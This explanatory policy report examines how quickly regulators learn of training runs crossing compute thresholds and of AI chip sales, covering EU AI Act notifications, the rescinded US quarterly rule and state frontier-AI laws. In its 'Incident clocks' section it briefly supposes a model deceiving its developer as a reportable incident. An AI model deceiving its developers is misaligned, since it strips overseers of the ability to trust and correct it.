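# Detecting and reporting compute-threshold crossings and AI chip sales in near real time

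## What has to be detected, and where the time goes

Developers train the most capable AI models by passing a very large body of data through them while software repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside each model. This takes thousands of AI chips, processors specialised for this kind of arithmetic, working together for weeks or months. Only a handful of firms can make such chips, and a data centre full of them can draw as much power as a city. Hardware on that scale is hard to hide, so governments and researchers who want to oversee advanced AI try to track it.

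Two kinds of event have to be detected. The first is a training run passing the amount of computation at which legal duties begin. The second is an advanced chip changing owner or location, through a sale, resale, export or move between data centres. News of either often arrives months late.

There are far more chips to track than threshold crossings. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, puts the number of models above the European Union's threshold at 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the world stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million, and each can be sold or moved more than once. Officials could look into every threshold crossing by hand, but not every chip.

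### Training compute as a legal trigger

The size of a training run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes. Each operation is an elementary calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled, which would make FLOP/s the speedometer reading. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives an example using Nvidia's A100, an older chip that can do 312 trillion operations a second. One A100 running for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, so a developer would need about 53,000 of them to reach 10^25 FLOP in that week. This assumes the chips run at full speed, which no real run achieves.

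The European Union attaches duties to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its threshold at 10^26. Lawmakers chose training compute as the measure for practical reasons. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, a pattern described by "scaling laws", so a developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold generally gets a worse model. Compute is also a single number that cloud companies can check without seeing anyone's data or code. Because it tracks cost, a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

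There is less agreement on which compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long main run, while the EU's law also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at usually about 1% of pre-training compute and at most about 14% among large models. That can still push a model over a threshold after the main run ends. For example, a model that finishes pre-training at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then receives another 14% passes 10^25.

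Critics object that training compute is a poor proxy for danger, and Heim and Koessler concede much of this. Compute correlates with a model's error, error with capability, and capability with risk, but each of these correlations is loose. Better algorithms also make a fixed threshold less effective over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites an estimate that algorithmic improvements have the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that rate, a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model in three years with about 6 × 10^24 operations. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that existing thresholds ignore inference, the computation used to run a finished model, even though more inference can improve a model's performance.

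The usual reply is that a threshold is only a first filter. It picks out models for closer study, and capability tests then determine which safeguards each one needs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what ought to attract scrutiny and what regulators can measure. That seems right, and compute has the added advantage that outsiders can track it during a training run. But the filter works only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters and models trained below the threshold stay harmless, two conditions set out in *The Closing Window* (2026).

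### Who holds the first record

An overseer can learn of an event only after somebody has recorded it. The developer normally records a training run, in logs that show the run's progress and how many chips it is using. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider also has a record, because it bills by the chip-hour (one chip in use for one hour). The provider knows who the customer is and how many chip-hours it used, but not necessarily what it used them for. A data-centre operator may know even less, perhaps only that a hall has drawn close to full power for six weeks.

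*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the existing threshold regimes it examined rely on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical way to check them. Self-reporting works for what *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls declared uses of compute. For undeclared uses, the overseer has to get the record from an instrument or from someone other than the developer.

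Records of chip sales are most complete at the start of the supply chain and less complete further along. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, so tracking from the factory is feasible. The chipmaker knows its first buyer. After that, distributors and server builders hold the records, as does customs if the goods cross a border. A resale inside one country may be recorded only in the buyer's and seller's books.

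The public evidence also shows much more about who owns the chips than about where they are. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips (78%) to an owning company, but has identified the buildings that house only about 15%. Its search for buildings covered only large sites, so a determined government could locate more.

### The parts of a delay

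Detection lag is the time from the event until the overseer knows of it. It has three parts:

- Recording delay runs from the event until someone writes it down.
- Reporting delay runs from the record until the overseer receives it.
- Recognition delay runs from receipt until the overseer grasps what the record means.

Suppose a distributor resells a batch of servers on 3 March. Its accounts department books the sale on 31 March and files a quarterly return on 30 April. On 9 July an official notices that the buyer shares an address with a company barred from buying such chips. Detection takes 128 days: 28 for recording, 30 for reporting and 70 for recognition. If the government stops further sales in September, the weeks from 9 July until then are response lag, which better detection would not shorten.

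The parts of the delay need different remedies. Instruments can make recognition almost instant. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), a monitor reading a chip's electric current raised an alarm a median of 3 seconds after hidden training began. Inspection is slower, and speeding it up requires examining more chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training and that inspectors examine a random sample of chips. Among 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to examine roughly 770 a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. For a run of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, they would have to examine only 60 a year, because the run occupies far more chips.

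Most of the schemes now in force or under discussion depend on reports, and many reports are periodic. Their delay follows from simple arithmetic. Let P be the length of the reporting period and d the time allowed for filing after it closes. An event on the first day of the period waits the whole of P before the period ends, and an event on the last day hardly waits at all. If events fall evenly across the period, the average wait is P/2, and the filing delay comes on top:

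average lag = P/2 + d

worst-case lag = P + d

For a quarterly report due 30 days after the quarter ends, P is about 90 and d is 30, so the average lag is 75 days and the worst case is 120. Even an event on the last day of the quarter goes unreported for 30 days if the filer uses all the time allowed. Monthly reports with the same filing delay would cut the average to 45 days and the worst case to 60. Keeping quarterly reports but cutting the filing delay to five days would give an average of 50 days and a worst case of 95. A duty to report within a fixed number of days of the event would remove P. All these figures assume instant recording and recognition, so real lags are longer.

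### How long a run takes to reach a threshold

Whether 75 days is long depends on how fast the thing under observation moves. For a training run the time to reach a threshold of C operations is

T = C / (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic; the rest is lost while chips wait for data or for one another. Nvidia's H100, the usual unit of comparison, has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision that Shavit assumes. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second, so they reach 10^25 FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or 2.9 days, and 10^26 in 29 days. With 10,000 chips, reaching each total takes ten times as long.

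According to Epoch AI, a cluster of 100,000 was the largest in the world in September 2024, and the record has since doubled about every seven months. By August 2026, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page put that site, in Memphis, Tennessee, at the capacity of about 1,112,000 H100s. The table applies the formula to all three sizes. Its last column is for a training run the size of Grok 4's, which Epoch AI listed in July 2026 as the largest known.

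| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days | about 4 years |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 145 days |
| 1,112,000 | 6 hours | 2.6 days | 13 days |

The bottom row is a limiting case because it assumes that one run uses all of Colossus 2, a site three companies share. The 100,000-chip cluster needs 39 days to reach 10^26 at 30% utilisation, but only 23 at 50%. An observer who knows the number of chips and the starting date but not the utilisation can therefore misjudge the crossing date by a week or more in either direction.

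A quarterly report takes an average of 75 days to arrive, and in that time the 100,000 chips in the middle row can perform another 2.6 × 10^26 operations. An official who reads that a run has passed 10^25 may be reading about a model that has since passed 10^26.

### What "near real time" can mean

Nuclear inspectors faced this problem long ago, and the time they allow for detection depends on the material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses the term "near real time accountancy" for a system in which a plant operator keeps itemised data on its nuclear material and makes them available to the agency almost as they change. Inspectors can then draw up a balance more often than at the annual stocktaking. How often they need to do so depends on the material's conversion time, the agency's estimate of how long a state would need to turn it into metal parts for a weapon. This is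 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, one to three months if it is still in irradiated fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* gives the rule that the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time.

By the same reasoning, near real time for a training run can be taken to mean a lag that is short compared with the run. The original GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who waits can start later with better chips and algorithms. For a run of three to nine months, a lag of a few days is near real time, but a lag of 75 days would take up most of a run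 like GPT-4's. A stricter test compares the lag with the time left in the run after the crossing, because that is when an overseer can still intervene before the model is finished. If a run ends just above the threshold, almost no time is left.

For a chip, the counterpart of conversion time is the time needed to move it out of the overseer's reach, either into a country where the overseer has no inspectors or through so many resales that nobody can trace it. Shavit notes that AI chips generally sit in servers that are easy to remove, so owners could send them to a neutral site for inspection. The same ease of removal helps smugglers. Crated servers in a warehouse can leave by air within days, while racks in a working data centre take longer to strip out. An overseer relying on quarterly reports will usually learn of a move only after it is complete.

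### Detecting a crossing and forecasting one

Detecting a crossing means establishing that a run's total has already passed the threshold, but an overseer can also try to forecast one from the developer's plan. Developers know how large a model they intend to train and on how much data. For an ordinary language model, a common approximation of training compute is six operations per parameter (each adjustable number in the model) for every token (fragment of text) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler note that companies make such estimates carefully before they start, because a large run ties up tens of thousands of chips. A law can therefore require notice of the plan, which can arrive before the crossing.

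But a forecast can turn out to be wrong because plans change. A run may fail early, leaving the overseer prepared for a model that never exists, or a developer may extend a run it had meant to stop at 9 × 10^24. The overseer also has to rely on the developer to forecast honestly.

Outsiders have to forecast from computing capacity, which tells them much less. They can estimate how soon a crossing is possible, but can tell little about whether one is under way. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size in a month. Microsoft could instead use the chips for one much larger run, or use them all month to answer users' questions, which would cross no threshold.

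Shavit's inspection scheme guarantees detection only of runs that reach about twice the threshold, because a snapshot taken before the threshold doesn't prove that the developer went on to cross it. Inspectors can catch a run before it crosses by setting the alarm at a fraction of the threshold, but this would also flag developers who would have stopped in time. For a run on 100,000 H100s, an alarm at half the threshold would leave about two weeks before the crossing if the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and a day and a half if it is 10^25.

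## The European Union's two-week notification

The EU's AI Act requires developers to report a threshold crossing within two weeks, without waiting for a reporting period to end. The two-week period can also start before the crossing, and often should.

### Articles 51 and 52

The Act places its heaviest duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models and could therefore do harm on a large scale. These providers must test their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against cyberattack. Because capability is hard to measure, Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this class once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51* and *Article 52* pages carry the wording now in force.

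Article 52 then requires the provider to notify the Commission, the EU's executive, "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the threshold or it becomes known that the model will do so. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument and end only if the Commission accepts it.

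Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops a model (or has one developed) and places it on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A developer that trains a model purely for its own research, with no plan to offer it in Europe, therefore does not have to notify the Commission. But the Commission treats some internal use as placing on the market, for example when a model runs processes essential to a service that the company sells. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

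### How a provider counts

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider may calculate training compute from either the hardware or the model. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

In the hardware method, the provider estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation. In one of the guidelines' examples, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia A100s. At 300 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation, that is about 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold.

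The other method counts the operations in one full pass of data through the model and back, then multiplies by the number of passes. For most large language models, this works out to six operations per parameter per token. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Both methods can use figures from a plan as well as from logs.

The guidelines require the provider's estimate to be accurate, in its best judgement, to within 30%. That margin is wide enough that a provider that estimates 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have a true total just above the 10^25 threshold. The guidelines also count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Many chips run faster at lower precision, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can reach the threshold sooner on the same chips.

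A provider generally counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate synthetic training data that is not public. If it generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. If it builds on the weights (the trained parameters) of an existing model, it adds the compute that went into them. It may leave out safety evaluations, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score a model's answers during training.

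It may also leave out the training of a "parent" model in distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. This seems to be the most consequential exclusion. Suppose a developer uses 10^26 FLOP to train a parent and 3 × 10^24 to train a distilled model, including the compute for generating its training data. The smaller model stays well below the threshold, though it may owe much of its ability to the larger run. If the developer never places the parent on the EU market, the Commission may not learn of either model.

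### When the clock starts

The Act's preamble states, as Heim and Koessler do, that developers can tell in advance whether a model will cross the threshold. Under the guidelines, a provider is therefore expected to estimate the total compute before pre-training starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the two-week notification period begins. If it is below, the provider has to keep tracking its actual and expected compute, and notify if the total turns out to be above the threshold.

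The effect on timing is easiest to see with a fast run. The cluster of 100,000 H100s needs 2.9 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, so a run that starts at 00:00 on 1 April crosses the threshold late on 3 April. The table shows the last lawful day for the notification.

| When the provider knows the run will cross | Last day to notify | Distance from the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March, when it settles the plan | 15 March | 19 days before |
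| 31 March, in an estimate the day before training | 14 April | 11 days after |
| 3 April, at the crossing itself | 17 April | 14 days after |

The date in the last row would be hard to defend for a planned run, since a developer would not commit 100,000 chips without a good idea of the total compute. But a developer could arrive at that date honestly if its plans changed. If it meant to stop at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then decided to continue, it would cross the threshold after only seven more hours. By the end of 17 April, the cluster could have performed 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly six times the threshold.

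More generally, let g be the number of days between the provider's knowing and the start of training, and T the number of days from the start to the crossing. If the provider uses its full two weeks, then

lag = 14 − (g + T)

and a negative result means advance warning. With 10,000 chips, T is 29 days, so the Commission hears at least 15 days ahead even if the provider makes its estimate on the first morning. With 100,000 chips, the provider has to know about 11 days before training starts for the notice to arrive before the crossing. On a cluster of a million chips, T is a matter of hours and everything depends on g. Planning a run of that size surely takes more than two weeks, so compliant providers should normally give advance notice. But the date on which a company "knew" exists only in its own files, and a company that settles its final estimate late gains time.

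The notification also contains fairly little information. The guidelines chiefly call for the estimated total compute, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider estimated it. A notice sent before training is a forecast, and Article 52 does not require a second notice on the day the run crosses the threshold. The Commission can learn three weeks early that a run is expected to cross and still not know when it did, or whether it failed first.

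### Models that change after training

A provider's own later work on a model counts as part of the same model. The Commission interprets a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run and continuing after release, so the compute total keeps growing. A model that goes on sale at 9 × 10^24 FLOP can cross the threshold months later through fine-tuning, and the duty to notify arises then.

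A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself only if the change is significant. Under the guidelines, a change is significant if it uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original model. If the company cannot determine or estimate that figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP when the original is a systemic-risk model. A company that makes a significant change to a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission of its own version.

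The one-third rule leaves a small gap. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it using 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. But the first company never crossed the threshold, and the second added only 31% of the original compute, so on this test neither has to notify. The Commission calls the test indicative and could decide a particular case differently. It also expects that few modifications currently meet the test.

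### What the AI Office can do about an unreported model

The AI Office, part of the Commission, handles enforcement. The Commission told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

If the Commission learns of a systemic-risk model that the provider has not notified, it can designate the model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative. Under the guidelines, the provider's duties still apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the provider may be fined for failing to notify. The Commission can also designate a model that never reached 10^25 FLOP if it judges the model's capabilities or impact equivalent. The Commission's summary of the criteria includes capability tests, the number of users and the model's access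 to tools. The duties for a model designated this way begin when the provider learns of the decision, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

Designation depends on somebody noticing the model. The scientific panel, a body of independent experts, can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The panel has 60 members and had held its first meeting by the start of August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The developer's own staff can also alert the office. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a whistleblower tool that lets engineers, contractors and compliance officers report and answer follow-up questions anonymously. An engineer who has seen the training logs could give the AI Office a compute figure that no outsider has.

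Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model from the market, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to designate models took effect a year earlier. None of these powers lets the office see directly how anyone is using chips. Article 52 also sets no deadline for designation, so if a provider does not report a model, the 14-day limit means little and detection could take indefinitely long.

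### The public record by December 2026

The Commission has not made public how many notifications it has received. Article 52 requires it to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but no official list appears to have come out by early December 2026, and no designation has been publicly confirmed. In its FAQ, the Commission reports only that the AI Office received information from providers during the first year and held technical discussions with them about compliance. Outsiders cannot tell from this whether the two-week notification requirement is working.

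The European Commission has begun formal enforcement by requesting information from AI providers. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*; Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq reports that one set of requests concerned safety, security and monitoring, and that another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was still reviewing replies in October, some of them from Chinese firms, and that a request does not imply a breach. None of these accounts mentions a missed notification.

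According to Mätzler's article, providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties. This suggests that the AI Office keeps some working list of them, whether from notifications or from its own research.

An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change the duties on general-purpose models, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains. The Commission's consolidated text of that date shows no amendment to Article 51 or 52, and the threshold is still 10^25 FLOP.

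The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, because Article 51 empowers it to do so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one.

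### Self-reported totals and a low threshold

Critics point out that the system, like other threshold regimes, relies on the provider's own count. Its defenders can reply that only the provider has the full record, that it must document its assumptions, and that the fines are large: 3% of turnover is €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. Staff can also expose a false figure, and outside researchers publish estimates. This is a fair answer for the largest models, because a developer could hardly pass off a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP as one of 9 × 10^24. It is much weaker for developers the AI Office does not know about and for runs near the threshold, where the permitted margin of error can determine whether a run counts as crossing it.

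The other complaint is that 10^25 FLOP no longer identifies the most capable models. Bertuzzi wrote in April 2026 that the threshold reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months. The Centre for the Governance of AI also forecasts many models above the threshold in 2028. Each model adds a notification for the AI Office to read, and the office has a few dozen safety specialists. Before enforcement began, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and advocacy group, argued that regulators should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

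The EU AI Act defines the systemic-risk class by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve, even if the compute threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP. A provider whose model is just above the threshold can argue that it is now unexceptional, and the Commission has committed to considering how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. But the provider has to supply the evidence, and the Commission has to assess it, give reasons and hear the provider before any refusal. If hundreds of models cross the threshold, the Commission could take much longer to decide which ones belong in the class than providers take to report them.

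Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would reduce the Commission's caseload and give it more warning. The 100,000-chip cluster takes 29 days to reach that threshold, so even a provider that made its estimate on the first day of training would have to notify the Commission about two weeks before the crossing. But the Commission would no longer be notified automatically of models between the two values, including distilled models that are more capable than one would expect from their training compute. It would have to find and designate the dangerous ones itself.

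## The American reporting duty at 10^26 operations and what followed it

The United States set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations in 2023, ten times the EU's. Officials then designed a system through which the government would have learned of training runs up to six months before they began, but the system never fully came into force. Three states have since adopted the same figure to decide which companies have safety duties, but none requires a developer to report that a run has crossed it.

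### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from two groups (Federal Register, 2023). The first was companies developing "dual-use foundation models", which are broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security or public health. These companies had to report their current and planned training, who held the model's weights, how the company protected those weights, and what red-team tests (deliberate attempts to bring out dangerous behaviour) had found. The second group was anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, who had to report its location and total computing power.

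Until the Commerce Department set technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, which 1,000 H100s can reach in about three days. The order also called for a separate rule on cloud providers with foreign customers.

The reporting duty was based on the Defense Production Act, which lets the President demand information from industry for national defence. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning models covered by the duty. Such a survey reaches only companies BIS already knows about, whereas a standing rule would require the others to come forward.

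### The proposed quarterly rule

BIS published a proposed reporting rule for comment in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024. A company would have to email BIS each quarter if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, was acquiring or building a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The emails would be due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, and the one due on 15 April would cover everything planned until 15 October.

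The first email would only have to identify the activity. BIS would then send questions about training plans, security, ownership of the weights and test results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to supply anything missing from an incomplete answer, or seven days to clarify a complete one. After reporting once, a company with nothing further to report would have to confirm that in writing for seven quarters.

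Under the proposed rule, a cluster was reportable if its machines were connected, directly or through one another, by a network faster than 300 gigabits a second, and if its theoretical peak exceeded 10^20 operations a second for AI training. At 16-bit precision, that is about 100,000 H100s. The executive order had set the network speed at 100 gigabits a second and counted only machines in a single data centre. The proposed rule dropped the single-data-centre condition, so machines in several buildings joined by fast links could count as one cluster.

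BIS took comments until 11 October 2024. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule, so no quarterly notification fell due. The authority for the rule came from the Defense Production Act, so a later administration could propose a similar rule without new legislation as long as Congress keeps the Act in force.

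### Reports of past runs and reports of plans

For a run that has already begun, quarterly reports to BIS would arrive well after the run crosses the threshold. With a 90-day quarter and 15 days to file, the delay would average 60 days and could reach 105. The six-month look-ahead would give much earlier notice, provided the company settles its plans early. The table shows when BIS would have learned of three runs at 40% utilisation.

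| H100-equivalents | Plan settled | Run starts | Run crosses 10^26 | BIS hears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 January | 1 June | 30 June | 15 January, 166 days before the crossing |
| 100,000 | 20 April | 1 June | 30 June | 15 July, 15 days after the crossing |
| 1,112,000 | 20 April | 1 May | 3 May | 15 July, 73 days after the crossing |

The run in the bottom row could reach 5 × 10^26 operations by 14 May, which is about the size of Grok 4's training run. BIS would learn of the run two months after it ended, even though the company had followed the rule exactly.

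A company that settles its plan at least six months before the start must give BIS three to six months' warning. If it settles the plan less than three months before, the decision and the start can both fall between two filing dates, and BIS may get no warning. The EU's two-week limit avoids this gap, since a company that settles its plan on 20 April must give notice by 4 May. BIS could have closed most of the gap by also requiring an update within two weeks of any change of plan.

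Details would have taken longer. The proposal set no deadline for BIS to send its questions. Even if BIS sent them on the day of the notification and each later request on the day an answer arrived, a company using its full 30, 14 and 7 days to respond could take 51 days to finish. A run on 100,000 H100s that began the day after the April notification would cross 10^26 operations on 15 May, the day the first answers would be due on that schedule.

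### Checking a plan

Officials can check a report of a planned training run only against later events, so the plan has to be specific. They could not show that a company had misreported a plan "to train a large model this year". If the plan names a cluster, a starting date and an expected number of operations, they can compare each detail with what happened. The proposed rule did not require these details, so BIS would have had to ask for them.

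The quarterly cycle would have helped, because the July and October reports would show whether the run announced in April had taken place. The written confirmations would also have helped, because a company that says nothing can more easily claim to have misunderstood the rule than one that has stated in writing that it has no reportable activity.

The cluster reports would have let BIS compare a company's planned training runs with the chips it had. Suppose a company reports 100,000 H100s and no planned run. In six months at 40% utilisation, those chips could perform 6.3 × 10^26 operations, enough for six runs at the threshold, and BIS could reasonably ask what they were for. The company might answer that the chips were serving users. To test that answer, BIS would need records of how the company had used them, which the proposed rule did not provide for. The Defense Production Act allows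 the government to inspect records and premises and take sworn testimony, but the proposal did not set up an inspection programme.

A company could also have avoided the cluster report by keeping each cluster at 90,000 H100s and joining the clusters by slower links. It would still have had to report a run of more than 10^26 operations across several of them, but BIS would have had no cluster report to compare the run with.

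### Burden and confidentiality

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in September 2024 and that they would spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on the reports. If there were 15, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's work, which is a small burden for a company that can afford 100,000 chips. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Omaar (2024) objected instead to the use of computing thresholds.

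Confidentiality seems the more serious worry. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. The Defense Production Act forbids publication unless the President determines that withholding the information would be contrary to the national defence. That protects companies from disclosure to competitors, but not from theft. BIS would have held the training plans, cluster locations and security arrangements of every leading American developer in one place. A foreign intelligence service would value that collection, and more frequent or detailed reports would make it more valuable.

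### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027. The three laws share most of their definitions. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). A "frontier developer" is one that has trained such a model or begun to.

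A developer that meets the compute test must publish a transparency report when it releases a model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. If the company and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer". It must then publish a safety framework and, normally every three months, send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models.

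California and New York count a company as a frontier developer once it has started training a model and "intends to use" enough compute, so these duties can apply weeks before the run crosses 10^26 operations. The Illinois definition does not mention intention, which makes it less clear when a company becomes a frontier developer. But none of the three states requires a company to tell a regulator that a run has started or crossed the threshold. The transparency report must give a release date, languages and intended uses, but need not state how much compute was used in training. A quarterly summary may reveal that a company is using a new model internally, but not necessarily when the company trained it or how much compute the training took.

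| State | Incident report due | Registration of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovery | None |
| New York | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred | Before developing or operating a frontier model; renewed every two years |
| Illinois | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe that an incident occurred | Before developing or operating a frontier model; renewed every year |

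Registration is the closest thing to a report that a developer has crossed the threshold. New York and Illinois bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, and both states must publish a list of the companies that have filed one. A company's first appearance on the list therefore suggests that it has begun, or is about to begin, its first run above 10^26. The list doesn't reveal later runs, because the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and a registered developer can start another run without updating it.

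The revenue test also lets a start-up with billions of dollars from investors but few sales cross 10^26 operations without registering anywhere. A company that should have registered but didn't faces a fine of $1,000 a day on top of any other penalty. That adds up to $365,000 a year, which is trivial for a firm with revenues above $500 million. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York has opened its registration portal and may take action against companies that do not use it, but that a spokesperson declined to explain how.

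### Incident clocks

Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and the clock starts only after something has gone wrong. The three laws define such an incident in almost the same words. It can be theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, or a loss of control that kills or injures someone. It can also be a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority.

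Suppose a run crosses 10^26 on 30 April, with the New York law in force, and on 10 May the developer finds that the model has been deceiving it in this way. The developer must report the incident to New York by 13 May and to California by 25 May. Without the deception, neither state would receive an incident report, and both might first learn of the model from a quarterly summary or at its release. Both deadlines run from the date of discovery, however long the developer took to notice. An incident can go undiscovered for months, whereas a developer can anticipate a crossing.

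From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and give it all the materials it reasonably needs. The auditor must check compliance with the safety and transparency duties, so it may have to establish which models exceed 10^26 operations. An annual audit is far too slow to detect a training run in near real time, but it could expose a model that a company had left out of its other filings.

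The states could later require developers to report crossings. New York's new AI office may adopt further reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency, and a notice of large training runs could plausibly qualify. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether anyone else can verify it. In the meantime, companies will mostly keep the evidence themselves. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises developers to write a memorandum recording, among other things, the computing assumptions behind their classification. The memorandum would be useful to an investigator, but the company does not have to file it.

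### Government access before release

The federal government returned to the subject on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Instead of setting a compute threshold, the order directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' ability to carry out or assist cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

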